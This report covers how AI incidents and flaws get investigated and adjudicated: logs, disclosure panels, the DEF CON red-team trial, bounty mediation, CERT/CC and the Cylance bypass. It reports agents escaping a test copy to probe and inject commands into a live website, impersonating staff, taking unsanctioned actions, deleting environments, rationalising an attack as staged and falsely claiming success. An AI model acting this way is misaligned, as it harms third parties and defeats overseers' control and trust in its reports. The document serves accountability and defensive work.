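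A developer can also change its mind about the cause. On July 30 Anthropic judged the first three break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). On August 31 it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The model that uploaded the package had noted that doing so on the real internet would be an attack, but then concluded from the systems' 2026 date that they were staged. That passage was already public in July, so Anthropic mainly changed its interpretation. Anyone who relied on the company's statement to rule on the cause in early August would have endorsed an explanation that the company revised later that month.

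### When someone else has the records

The developer loses this advantage when another organisation runs the agent. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had the transcripts and published its findings on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

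Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group, each published an account of the same events in November 2026. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both accounts. Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that were not there. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject database commands and impersonated Epoch staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the live site's IP address and returned to the live site twice. An investigator therefore cannot always rely on a test copy to reproduce an incident.

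Each organisation had information the other lacked. A website's log can record the probing and the injected commands, but not the instructions that led the agents to do this. Trajectory had those instructions, and it also admitted to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which Epoch could not have learned from its own server. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. They published on the same day, so they had probably talked beforehand, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence than if they had had no contact. Their server and session logs would still be separate records.

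### Two disputed attributions

The press accounts of the AWS outage of December 2025 and Amazon's reply can both be true: the coding tool Kiro may have deleted the environment, and someone may have given it the wrong permissions. Amazon's further argument, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, is a claim about probabilities that somebody could test. Let *a* be the chance that the agent, with that task and those permissions, deletes the environment, and *h* the chance that an engineer working by hand does so. If *a* is larger than *h*, the share of such outages that the use of the agent adds is

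1 − *h* / *a*.

If the agent would take this action twice in a hundred attempts and an engineer once in a thousand, 95 per cent of the risk is attributable to using the agent, and "user error" is a poor description of the cause. If the two chances are equal, that share is zero and Amazon's description is right. Neither the press accounts nor Amazon's reply gave these numbers. The evidence supports the claims that the tool was involved and that the permissions were badly set, but it doesn't establish whether a person would have been any safer.

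The second dispute began in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's tool Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and had got into a few of them. The company said AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders look for the same attack in their own logs. Dan Tentler, one of the sceptics, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could.

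Anthropic's report combined several claims that need different evidence. The company's session logs are good evidence that somebody used its accounts to attack others, but weaker evidence that any break-in succeeded, because Claude's output sometimes included false reports of obtaining working passwords, as Anthropic acknowledged. The victims' logs would settle whether the break-ins succeeded. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent for Claude's share of the work depends on what the company counted, since a person who picks the targets and approves the thefts may account for few of the actions and most of the important decisions. To link the group to a government, an investigator needs evidence from outside the sessions, such as who controlled the accounts and servers. The missing indicators are a good reason to withhold judgement on the successful break-ins and the Chinese connection, but not much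 reason to doubt that the misuse took place. Under the later American definition, the misuse would not count as a control incident, because people directed the attacks.

### Checking confidential logs from outside

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep logs private, since logs can contain customers' data or reveal unfixed weaknesses. One compromise is to publish a redacted transcript, as Anthropic promised to do for the run in which its model built the booby-trapped package. Readers can compare the transcript with the company's description of the run, but they can't tell what the redactions hide or whether the company has a worse transcript it didn't publish.

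A developer can also let a reviewer read everything under a confidentiality agreement. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw an unredacted internal assessment and sample data, but could not publish the company's answers to a checklist that METR had considered important. The reviewer can still disagree in public. METR (2026) agreed overall with a later Anthropic report, but noted minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. The public has to trust the reviewer, who has to trust that the developer has not handed over a selective sample.

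Choosing the sample at random would prevent that, but it works badly for rare events. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had a 96 per cent chance of seeing none of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer looking for incidents therefore needs permission to search the whole collection, using search terms the developer did not choose.

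Cryptography can show whether anyone has altered a log. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. Each night the developer could combine the fingerprints of that day's sessions into one and deposit it with an outsider. If the developer combines them in a tree, pairing fingerprints at each level, it can later prove that one session was in the deposit without revealing the others. For 481 million transcripts, the proof would need only 29 extra fingerprints. The method would also help customers with zero-retention contracts, who could keep the text themselves while the developer kept only the fingerprint.

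The proof covers only what happened to the log after the deposit. The developer could still have recorded a session wrongly or left it out. To catch an omission, the reviewer needs a record that the developer did not write, such as the hosting company's log. The reviewer can then search that record for agent commands that match no session in the developer's log. This works only for actions that reached someone else's systems.

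In the dental case, a reviewer could combine these methods. With the session record, the deposited fingerprint and the hosting log, the reviewer could tell both sides that the agent had sent the deletion command with the instruction file loaded, without having to show either side the rest of the log.

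## Panels that decide whether a system failed

Even when the records show that the dental firm's agent deleted the database with the instruction file loaded, somebody has to decide whether that was a failure. In ordinary software security, when a company rejects a reporter's claim, the reporter can often only publish it and hope that others agree. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed letting the reporter appeal to an independent panel. They argued that a developer should not alone decide whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else can check.

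### How an appeal would work

The panel would judge a system against its model card, a document the developer would have to publish stating what the system is for and where its limits lie. The card would cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the developer would give the product's purpose and as many measurable promises as possible. Under "scope", it would mainly list known problems that it can't or won't fix in the next year. In one of the paper's examples, a developer states that its malware detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand and misses one malicious file in ten, for any customer with more than 100 machines. A customer of that size could check the claim against its own records.

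A reporter submits the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they contradict the card. The developer first checks that the outputs match the report, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can also reject the report if it judges the examples to be a biased sample. The reporter can appeal against any rejection. If the developer says that private data refute the claim, the panel can ask to see the data. The panel and the developer then decide together whether the reporter may see them. If the data don't refute the claim, the panel recognises the flaw and the developer is supposed to start work on it.

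In the dental case, the panel could ask for the developer's test runs with and without the instruction file, which the developer would probably never give the firm. But the firm could lose because of evidence it is not allowed to read, so it would need good reason to trust the panel.

Cattell and colleagues don't specify who would appoint or pay their proposed panel. They also give it no penalties to impose, so a developer that ignored a ruling might risk only bad publicity. They suggest that the outside experts whom policymakers want to audit AI systems could also hear appeals, and they expect few appeals because most reporters and developers would settle directly. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON conference, later wrote in the group's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody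 had tested it.

### When the card is vague

A developer that writes a vague card leaves reporters little to hold it to. If the card says "our agent asks before deleting data in 99 per cent of cases", a reporter can test the claim and the developer can lose an appeal over it. A claim such as "our agent helps with software tasks" is too hard to contradict for that to happen. Cattell and colleagues call the card for one model from the French company Mistral "quite sparse and incomplete" for their purposes. Mistral had a respectable reason, since it intended other companies to adapt the model and build it into their own products, but a developer that simply wanted to avoid complaints could write the same card.

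Their partial remedy is a "common use" rule for general-purpose models. If enough people use a model for something its model card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope and people can report flaws in it. The threshold could be a share of users or a number of deployments, and somebody would review it perhaps every three or six months. When a report concerns a use not yet on the card, the panel would decide whether the use is common, assess the harm and consult the developer about technical constraints. It could then accept the report, suggest a change to the card or temporary safeguards, or call for public disclosure even though the problem remains out of scope.

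The rule would help the dental firm if the developer's manual didn't mention instruction files. Suppose a use counts as common once 10 per cent of business customers rely on it, and 60 per cent of business customers use these files to forbid dangerous commands. The firm could then report the deletion as a flaw. But the developer holds the usage figures, so the panel would need a right to see them.

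The answer is less clear if the manual says the file is only guidance. If common use can't override an express warning, a developer can escape the rule by adding a warning for every popular use. But if common use can override a warning, developers will have to answer for uses they told customers to avoid. Cattell and colleagues note that people generally understand a system's intent from product descriptions and community feedback as well. A panel could therefore read the manual alongside the advertising and give little weight to a warning on page 40 if the home page shows customers relying on the file.

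Precise promises also cause trouble. If a developer promises that its hiring model is free of demographic bias, then strictly speaking, even a slight bias breaks that promise. Cattell and colleagues say the panel might decline to recognise an error within industry standards. That is sensible, but the panel would then sometimes apply a standard that the developer never wrote down.

### Single failures and systematic flaws

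Users expect AI models to make some mistakes. The developer of a spam filter learns very little from one spam message in an inbox, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter is worth knowing about. Other failures are unacceptable even once. The evidence a panel needs depends on what the developer promised. If it promised that the dental agent would never delete live data without approval, the records of a single unapproved deletion are enough to prove it wrong. That deletion could be one of the allowed failures if the developer had instead promised that the agent would follow instructions 99 per cent of the time.

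Judges who tried out the process in 2024 noted in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that someone testing a system that behaves properly 99 per cent of the time needs only 100 attempts, on average, to find a failure. This is a good reason not to rewrite a model card over one bad answer, but it does not rebut the dental firm's main claim, which is about a single deletion.

For claims about a failure rate, the way the reporter chose the examples can matter more than how many of them failed. Suppose a developer promises in its card that at most 1 per cent of responses will be failures, and a reporter submits 20 prompts, 8 of which produced failures. If the reporter drew the prompts at random from those the promise covers, and the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of 8 or more failures is

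Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* prompts out of 20. This comes to about 1 in 88 billion, so the panel could safely conclude that the promise was false.

Now suppose the reporter tried 800 prompts, then submitted the 8 that failed and 12 that went well. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time, as the developer claimed, would produce 8 failures in 800 attempts on average. The two submissions could be identical, and the panel can tell them apart only with a full log of the attempts. The log might also show a less clear case, such as 8 failures in 300 attempts. A system with the failure rate the developer claimed would do at least that badly a little over 1 per cent of the time, so the panel might reasonably order more tests before ruling.

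A log is complete only if every attempt went through it. A reporter could experiment on a second account, or on a downloaded copy of a model whose weights are public, and then enter only the prompts that fail. To guard against this, the panel can ask the reporter what kind of prompt causes failures, then write 20 new prompts of that kind and run them itself. If the true failure rate for such prompts were 1 per cent, 3 or more failures in 20 would happen in only about one in a thousand such tests.

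Reporters should be free to search for weak spots, since that is how people find flaws. But "lying with statistics is possible on both sides," as AI Village wrote when it announced the 2024 trial. Reporters mislead when they select examples by result and present them as typical. Developers can mislead by quoting an overall failure rate. If a model fails on 40 per cent of questions about tenancy law, and these make up 1 per cent of its use, they add only 0.4 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The developer could truthfully advertise an overall rate below 1 per cent to a housing charity.

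### The DEF CON trial of 2024

The trial, Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), took place at DEF CON in August 2024. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Its target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote unachievable claims into the model card so that participants would have plenty to disprove. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, which earned them $7,400 from a prize pool of $10,000.

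The trial's software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not hide the successes among the prompts they ran in it. The software could not have recorded any experiments they ran on their own copies of OLMo.

AI Village's *Rubric* set out the judges' three criteria: whether the report showed a violation of the card, whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and whether the reporter had gathered and analysed the data soundly. The judges did quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage, often because the reports showed one example of a known kind of failure.

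After half a day of judging, the panel changed the rules. It raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that showed a need to change the model card, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that violated the card. It then rejudged all existing reports and paid more than 20 bounties, most for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the panel then stopped paying $50 for them. The judges also began requiring reports in English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

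Changing the rules was reasonable in an experiment, and reviewing the earlier reports again was fair to the people who had submitted them. But a jailbreak submitted on the Friday could earn $50, while one with equally good evidence submitted on the Saturday earned nothing. A panel whose rulings affected contracts or reputations would have to settle its standards before its first case.

One participant, Dustin Farley, was fairly new to language models. He recalls in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he went to the judges' table to ask what a model card was. He later ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, and the judges asked for more data. They were right to ask, because a model that fails once on a prompt is likely to fail on it again, so those 500 responses are much weaker evidence than responses to 500 different prompts. With more prompts he earned a $500 bounty, and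 his total came to $2,350, including a prize for his body of work. One of his last reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments.

### A successful report and its remedy

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it did so confidently. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recounts that he first submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each worked. The judges told him he was close but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more about other invented legal documents.

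The card he used did not mention legal advice. The Allen Institute had disclaimed that use in another document, which participants had not seen. After his report, the panel added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and does not replace a qualified professional.

The reporter's claim succeeded, but the remedy was a change to the documentation. A lawyer who ignored the warning could still get an invented statute from the same model. The next person to report an invented statute might be told that it is a known limitation, so a successful claim can make later claims harder. McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which a developer allows every use until somebody shows that it is unsafe. Under allowlisting, the developer names the uses it supports, and customers assume that it supports no others. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture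 of the two is probably best.

Allowlisting would give a panel clearer standards, though a cautious developer might list very little. Under either approach, a panel could accept a disclaimer for a rare use but ask for a technical fix for a use that many people are likely to continue. Legal questions to a general-purpose chatbot seem to call for a technical fix.

### The missing independent panel

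The judges at DEF CON came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety programme. AI Village volunteers and two companies that supplied software for the event helped the judges. Other volunteers represented the participants, discussing problems with their reports and helping to get the reports closer to acceptance.

AI Village had announced that independent experts would rule on disputes, but a flowchart in its *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* showed appeals going to the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues describe no ruling by either group, so the trial provided no evidence on whether an independent panel would have reached different decisions, or whether a developer would have accepted them. It did show that a developer's staff could judge 200 reports in public and improve their documentation as a result.

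The conditions were also unusually friendly. The developer was a research institute that had invited the attacks, nobody was claiming damages, and people who disagreed could argue their case in person. Several of the judges also helped write *To Err is AI*, a paper meant to describe the lessons from the developer's side.

One finding suggests that an independent panel would need to see how a system is configured. While processing reports, the judges found that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Participants couldn't see this setting. An outside panel with only their reports and the model card might have blamed the model or the filter for a fault in how the two were connected.

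Outside judges would also need varied expertise. The DEF CON panel had legal specialists to consult and had to look up whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous. Some rulings depended on why a user wanted information, or on what different cultures consider offensive. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

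AI Village's next trial, *Generative Red Team 3*, offers bounties for errors and gaps in the evaluations themselves. In 2024 the group had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, and it found that faulty ones could give false assurance. It announced the new trial for DEF CON in August 2025, but as of June 2026 its programme page still listed the event as running online "in about a month". Cattell had by then become more pessimistic, saying in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible" because documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate.

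A limited search found no later trial of an independent panel and no standing panel for AI flaws. A related proposal, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), recommends coordination centres that would send each flaw report to whoever subscribes to its subject. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. But the centres would not rule on a report that Meta rejected.

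### Who pays the mediator

Cattell and colleagues cite mediation at HackerOne, appeals at Bugcrowd, and the multi-level appeals process for CVE records as precedents for their panel. HackerOne and Bugcrowd regularly handle disputes over bug bounties (rewards for reported vulnerabilities), but the company whose decision is disputed is usually also their customer.

A reporter can ask HackerOne to mediate if a company breaks a commitment on its programme page or departs from broad industry standards. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform first emails the company, asking it to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the evidence and decides how far to press the case. Its *Navigating Hacker Mediations* tells customers that mediators can make recommendations, but under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* the company has complete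 discretion over whether to pay a reward.

Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* describes a feature that lets a reporter ask either Bugcrowd's triage team or the company to re-evaluate a decision. The people who rejected the report may therefore be the ones who reconsider it.

HackerOne's critics have focused on money. In late 2022 the company told TechTarget, for the article *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, that customers paid a subscription for the services they used. It had largely phased out an older fee of 20 per cent on each bounty. That fee gave HackerOne a reason to favour larger payments to reporters, but a subscription gives it a reason to keep the customer happy. John Jackson, a security researcher, said that HackerOne could lose a client by siding with a reporter. Katie Moussouris, its former chief policy officer, said it was "kind of misleading" for any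 platform to call such a process mediation.

HackerOne replied that it had ruled for the reporter in 74 per cent of valid mediation requests that year and the year before. This is some evidence against the charge that it always sided with customers. But HackerOne decided which requests were valid, and it counted any outcome that met industry standards as a success, which could include paying within a reasonable time. If, hypothetically, it had accepted only 200 of 1,000 requests as valid, 148 of the 1,000 reporters would have succeeded. The critics are not a random sample either, because people who are satisfied with mediation seldom contact journalists. The most useful figure would be the share of all requests in which a company reversed its decision about whether a flaw existed.

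A platform can also pay the reporter from its own funds. HackerOne had awarded $38,650 from a discretionary fund by that point in 2022. Intigriti, another bounty platform, sets out firmer rules in its *Mediation and compensation process*. A mediator from outside the triage team hears the case, and anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a former employee of the company, is disqualified. If the mediation team sides with the reporter and the company still doesn't offer enough, Intigriti pays up to €1,000, depending on severity. It may suspend a company that refuses to settle more than five such cases in a year. Even when Intigriti pays the reporter, the company can leave its original decision in place.

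Some disputes over bugs in cryptocurrency software can go to an independent arbitrator. Immunefi, a bounty platform for that industry, first offers non-binding mediation. If this fails, either side can take the case to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, provided the company has opted in. According to Clifford Chance's *LCAM Launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025), opting in is a standing offer to arbitrate, which a reporter accepts by filing a claim. The arbitrator can request the original bug reports from Immunefi and appoint a technical expert, and must rule within four months. The chamber publishes redacted rulings by default, so later parties can learn how arbitrators interpret the rules. In early 2025 the arrangement covered 41 bounty programmes. Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) notes that courts around the world can enforce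 the rulings.

| Route | Who reviews the dispute | What the company must do | Limits on the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne mediation | HackerOne staff | Nothing binding | Needs a positive reputation score; report closed less than three months ago |
| Bugcrowd re-evaluation | Bugcrowd's triage team or the company | Nothing binding | Two requests per report |
| Intigriti mediation | Intigriti employee outside the triage team | Nothing binding, but risks suspension | No help with findings outside the company's scope |
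| Immunefi arbitration | Independent arbitrator | Pay the award | Company must have opted in; whoever files pays from £7,500 |

As a first-time reporter, the dental firm would probably lack the positive score that HackerOne requires. In arbitration, the obstacle would be cost. A claim under the London rules costs at least £7,650 to bring, including a £150 registration fee. If the firm couldn't recover this money, a £20,000 claim would make financial sense only if the chance of winning were above 38 per cent, and a dispute over a $500 bounty would never be worth it. Immunefi defends the price as a deterrent to frivolous claims, and the chamber has provided a limited number of credits to cover it.

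An AI developer could make the same standing offer in its customer contracts. An arbitrator could then read the session record in confidence, appoint an expert to rerun the agent, and order the developer to pay if it had broken a promise. But the arbitrator would have to find that promise in the contract or the manual. If the developer had written only that its agent "helps with software tasks", the firm might pay £7,650 and lose its claim.

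## CERT/CC, FIRST and industry response bodies

A reporter who can't afford arbitration can take a rejected claim to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for free. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities. It can publish its own account of a problem even if the developer objects, but it can't order anyone to repair a product or compensate a customer. Industry networks mostly share information privately among their members, and the largest AI companies now have their own network.

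### How the response teams began

On 2 November 1988 a self-replicating program, or worm, spread to thousands of computers and brought the internet to a halt. Its creator, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment. Staff at universities and research centres spent two days stopping it, mostly by calling people they already knew. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how they wondered whether a repair they had received was another virus, and whether the person on the phone was really from MIT.

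DARPA, the US military research agency that sponsored the internet, responded by founding CERT/CC on what its first manager, Richard Pethia, called "a handshake agreement". The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week Pethia had found four people to work there part-time. Some of the early staff had no background in computer security, so they took down the details and passed them to someone who did. Their job was to answer the phone at any hour and help companies repair their software, but DARPA had given them no power over those companies.

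The next large worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected a separate network, DECnet, in 1989 and showed that one centre wasn't enough. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently, and their small errors hid the fact that they were all studying the same worm. The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents, since a customer, a toolmaker and a model developer may each describe one failure differently.

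In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the "CERT System" to share information. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies. Two years later the group renamed itself the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), because the old name implied that it was centered on Pittsburgh, where CERT/CC is based.

Outside pressure helped create several of the early national teams. A Danish academic network set up a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in 1991, after two hackers in Denmark had tried to get into NASA's computers. Australian universities had a similar problem in 1992. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they couldn't stop the attacks. Their government refused to fund a response team, but they started one anyway. Companies joined FIRST too, and by September 1996 they supplied 23 of its 59 members,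 more than any other sector. A FIRST task force expected competition and confidentiality agreements with customers to make it harder for company teams to cooperate. Slayton and Clarke find that this worry faded as people moved between universities, governments and businesses.

European teams were less willing to accept a coordinator above them. EuroCERT, a pilot project, began passing information between national teams in 1997. Some teams found it too top-down and thought it competed with their own work, and the teams never agreed on whether it should handle incidents or only forward messages. It closed in September 1999. A year later the same community launched Trusted Introducer, a service that listed response teams and, for a fee, checked them against published criteria. It had listed 55 teams and accredited eight by the end of 2001, and it was still running in 2020. The teams evidently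 preferred a service that vouched for other teams to one that directed their work. A body that rules on AI disputes should expect similar resistance from companies, which have more to lose from a ruling than the European teams had to lose from EuroCERT.

### What CERT/CC does when a developer says no

If the dental firm's developer replies that its agent worked as designed, the firm can write to CERT/CC, which accepts vulnerability reports from anyone about any product. Longpre and colleagues found that CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields and allows anonymous reports. Staff try to verify the report and then decide whether to help. They may turn down a valid report because it is minor or because they have no time, so a refusal doesn't mean the reporter was wrong.

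If CERT/CC accepts a report, it contacts the developer and passes on the reporter's name unless the reporter objects. It also sets a publication date, usually 45 days away. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45 days start with the initial report, but under its guide to coordination they start with the first attempt to reach the developer. CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule on 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and the main wording has barely changed since.

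CERT/CC shows the reporter and the developer a draft Vulnerability Note one to two weeks before publication, then publishes the note whether or not a fix exists. A developer that disagrees can send a statement, which CERT/CC adds to the note word for word, even after publication. By submitting a report, the reporter agrees that CERT/CC has the final decision on anything it coordinates or publishes on its own site, but remains free to publish elsewhere at any time.

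If a developer never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn companies that build on the product, and then publishes without the developer's side. This removes most of the advantage of ignoring a reporter. Publication doesn't settle who is right when the developer disputes the report, because readers get two accounts and have to decide which to act on. The developer has no duty to accept CERT/CC's account, but its customers may start asking about it.

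CERT/CC defends its 45-day deadline partly on the grounds that when researchers see no qualified body publishing a problem, they often feel they have to release it themselves to force the company to act. The staff consider 45 days already tough for a large organisation. They allow more time for hard changes, such as those to an operating system's core, and less when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability.

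A simple model shows why attacks make such a difference. Let *q* be the probability that attackers already know about a vulnerability, and *w* the share of users who would protect themselves after a warning. Suppose that attackers who know about it go after everyone, and that publication tells all of them. Silence leaves an expected share *q* of users exposed, while publication leaves 1 − *w*. If no repair is coming, publishing is better when

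*q* > 1 − *w*.

If 30 per cent of users would act on a warning, CERT/CC should publish once the chance that attackers know exceeds 70 per cent. Evidence of an attack raises that chance to 100 per cent, and a warning then helps if any user can act on it.

The dental agent deletes data during ordinary work, without an attacker, so *q* is effectively 1 from the start. A 45-day delay would give the developer time to check the claim, but it wouldn't keep anything useful from hackers, and other customers would go on running the agent with an administrator's key in the project folder. The delay suits jailbreaks much better, because anyone can copy a published prompt.

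CERT/CC might also decline the case. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The firm could argue that "no deletions without approval" is such a policy. But CERT/CC has no power to demand the session record or the hosting log. It is better placed to assess a weakness that its staff can reproduce than to establish what one agent did on one occasion.

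CERT/CC is also limited by its funding, because the US government pays for much of its work. CISA has sponsored CERT/CC's notes and cites them in its own alerts. In 2026 CISA prepared to move its casework from CERT/CC's reporting portal, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), to its own platform. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use the new platform after 17 November, though the old portal would stay open for reports to CERT/CC. CERT/CC did not announce a funding cut in the notice, but CISA would have less reason to pay for CERT/CC's casework once it ran its own. It could then weaken CERT/CC by cutting funding, without disputing any of its findings.

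### FIRST and the suspension of Huawei

FIRST decides which teams may join, but it does not decide whether disputed claims are true. Under its 1992 rules, an existing member had to nominate each new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. Applicants explained whom they served, how to reach them and how they kept messages secure. A company's team could meet every requirement even if the company wrongly denied a vulnerability in its own product.

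FIRST also maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a method for rating how severe a vulnerability is, but it leaves the scoring to others. If a reporter and the developer both use the method, and the reporter reaches 9 out of 10 while the developer reaches 4, FIRST won't choose between them.

FIRST members mainly gain contacts. Ken van Wyk, who joined CERT/CC in 1989, told Slayton and Clarke that people spoke more openly at FIRST's closed technical meetings, and that trust slowly built up over dinner afterwards. These relationships help when two teams have to stop an attack at midnight. They may also put an outside reporter like the dental firm's engineer at a disadvantage, since the developer's security staff may have known the coordinator for years and the engineer has never met either of them.

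Huawei's suspension in September 2019 tested FIRST's neutrality. FIRST, a non-profit corporation under American law, suspended the Chinese telecoms company's membership because the US government had restricted exports of American technology to it that May. FIRST had not found that Huawei's response team had mishandled a report or leaked a secret. The suspension cut Huawei off from FIRST's private channels, which other members could have used to warn it about vulnerabilities in its equipment. Slower warnings could harm anyone running that equipment, including customers in countries with no dispute with China.

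FIRST's suspension of Huawei over US export rules is good evidence that a network's host government can change who belongs to it. It is weak evidence about how FIRST would treat conflicting claims, because FIRST did not take sides in a technical dispute. Political hostility alone need not exclude anyone. Response teams from China, Korea and Japan took part in a joint drill in 2004, even though patriotic hackers in China and Korea had often attacked Japanese networks in the early 2000s. An AI response body based in the United States could face the same problem as FIRST if export rules covered a Chinese developer. It would be safer to let non-members submit reports and reply to them, as CERT/CC does, so that a developer that lost its membership could still answer an accusation.

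### The Cylance dispute

CERT/CC contradicted the developer of an AI product in 2019. Cylance, a BlackBerry company, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On 18 July the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get known malware past the software by adding text from a video game to the end of the file. Skylight withheld some details but gave Cylance no chance to fix the flaw first, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Cylance had released a patch by 21 July, and CERT/CC published its note on 1 August. The 45-day deadline played no part because the flaw was already public.

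Nobody denied that the trick worked, but the parties disagreed about how often it worked, how much of the product it affected, and whether the patch had solved the problem.

Skylight reported bypassing Cylance's antivirus with more than 83 per cent of 384 malicious files. Cylance's internal tests put the rate at 50 per cent. If Skylight's files had been a random sample, its margin of error would have been about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The two companies probably tested different files or counted different things. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives Skylight's rate as about 85 per cent alongside Cylance's figure, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way. CERT/CC was sensible to avoid a ruling, because the difference would not change how any customer defended itself. If each attempt is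 independent, an attacker needs an average of 1.2 attempts at Skylight's rate and two at Cylance's.

Skylight called its method a universal bypass. Cylance replied that the method got past one of the product's several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. CERT/CC left out the word "universal" and wrote that the researchers could disguise most known malicious files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, still describes Skylight's text as a "universal bypass string".

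Cylance and CERT/CC contradicted each other most clearly about the patch. Cylance said in its statement that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. In the same note, CERT/CC warned that the patch might not stop similar attacks and advised customers to add other protections. Cylance had removed the features of its model that were easiest to manipulate, but CERT/CC thought the remaining ones would almost certainly still let attackers fool the model.

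CERT/CC inferred this from the way similar neural networks had failed at recognising faces and road scenes, not from breaking the patched product. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. The inference was reasonable and extra protection costs little compared with an infection, so it was enough to justify a warning, but it would have been weak support for an order to refund customers. CERT/CC last revised the note on the day it was published, so the note doesn't show whether the patch held.

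CISA introduced a mistake in its alert about the note. The version it emailed on 2 August said that a remote attacker could "take control of an affected system". The archived version of CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) describes only a way to bypass detection, which is much less serious because malware that gets past an antivirus program still has to run and do its damage. Customers who read only the email would still have had the exaggerated claim. Bodies that pass on other people's findings need a way to send corrections to everyone who received the original.

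The Cylance case never got an entry in the CVE catalogue, which many customers use to decide what to patch. Cattell and colleagues contrast it with a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter, which did get one. To exploit the Proofpoint weakness, an attacker first had to collect many examples with the filter's scores and train a copy of its model. The Cylance attack required only adding text to a file. The catalogue's inclusion of only the more laborious attack suggests that nobody had a settled rule for machine-learning weaknesses. In 2021, staff at the Software Engineering Institute were still asking what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers.

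### CERT/CC's AI response team

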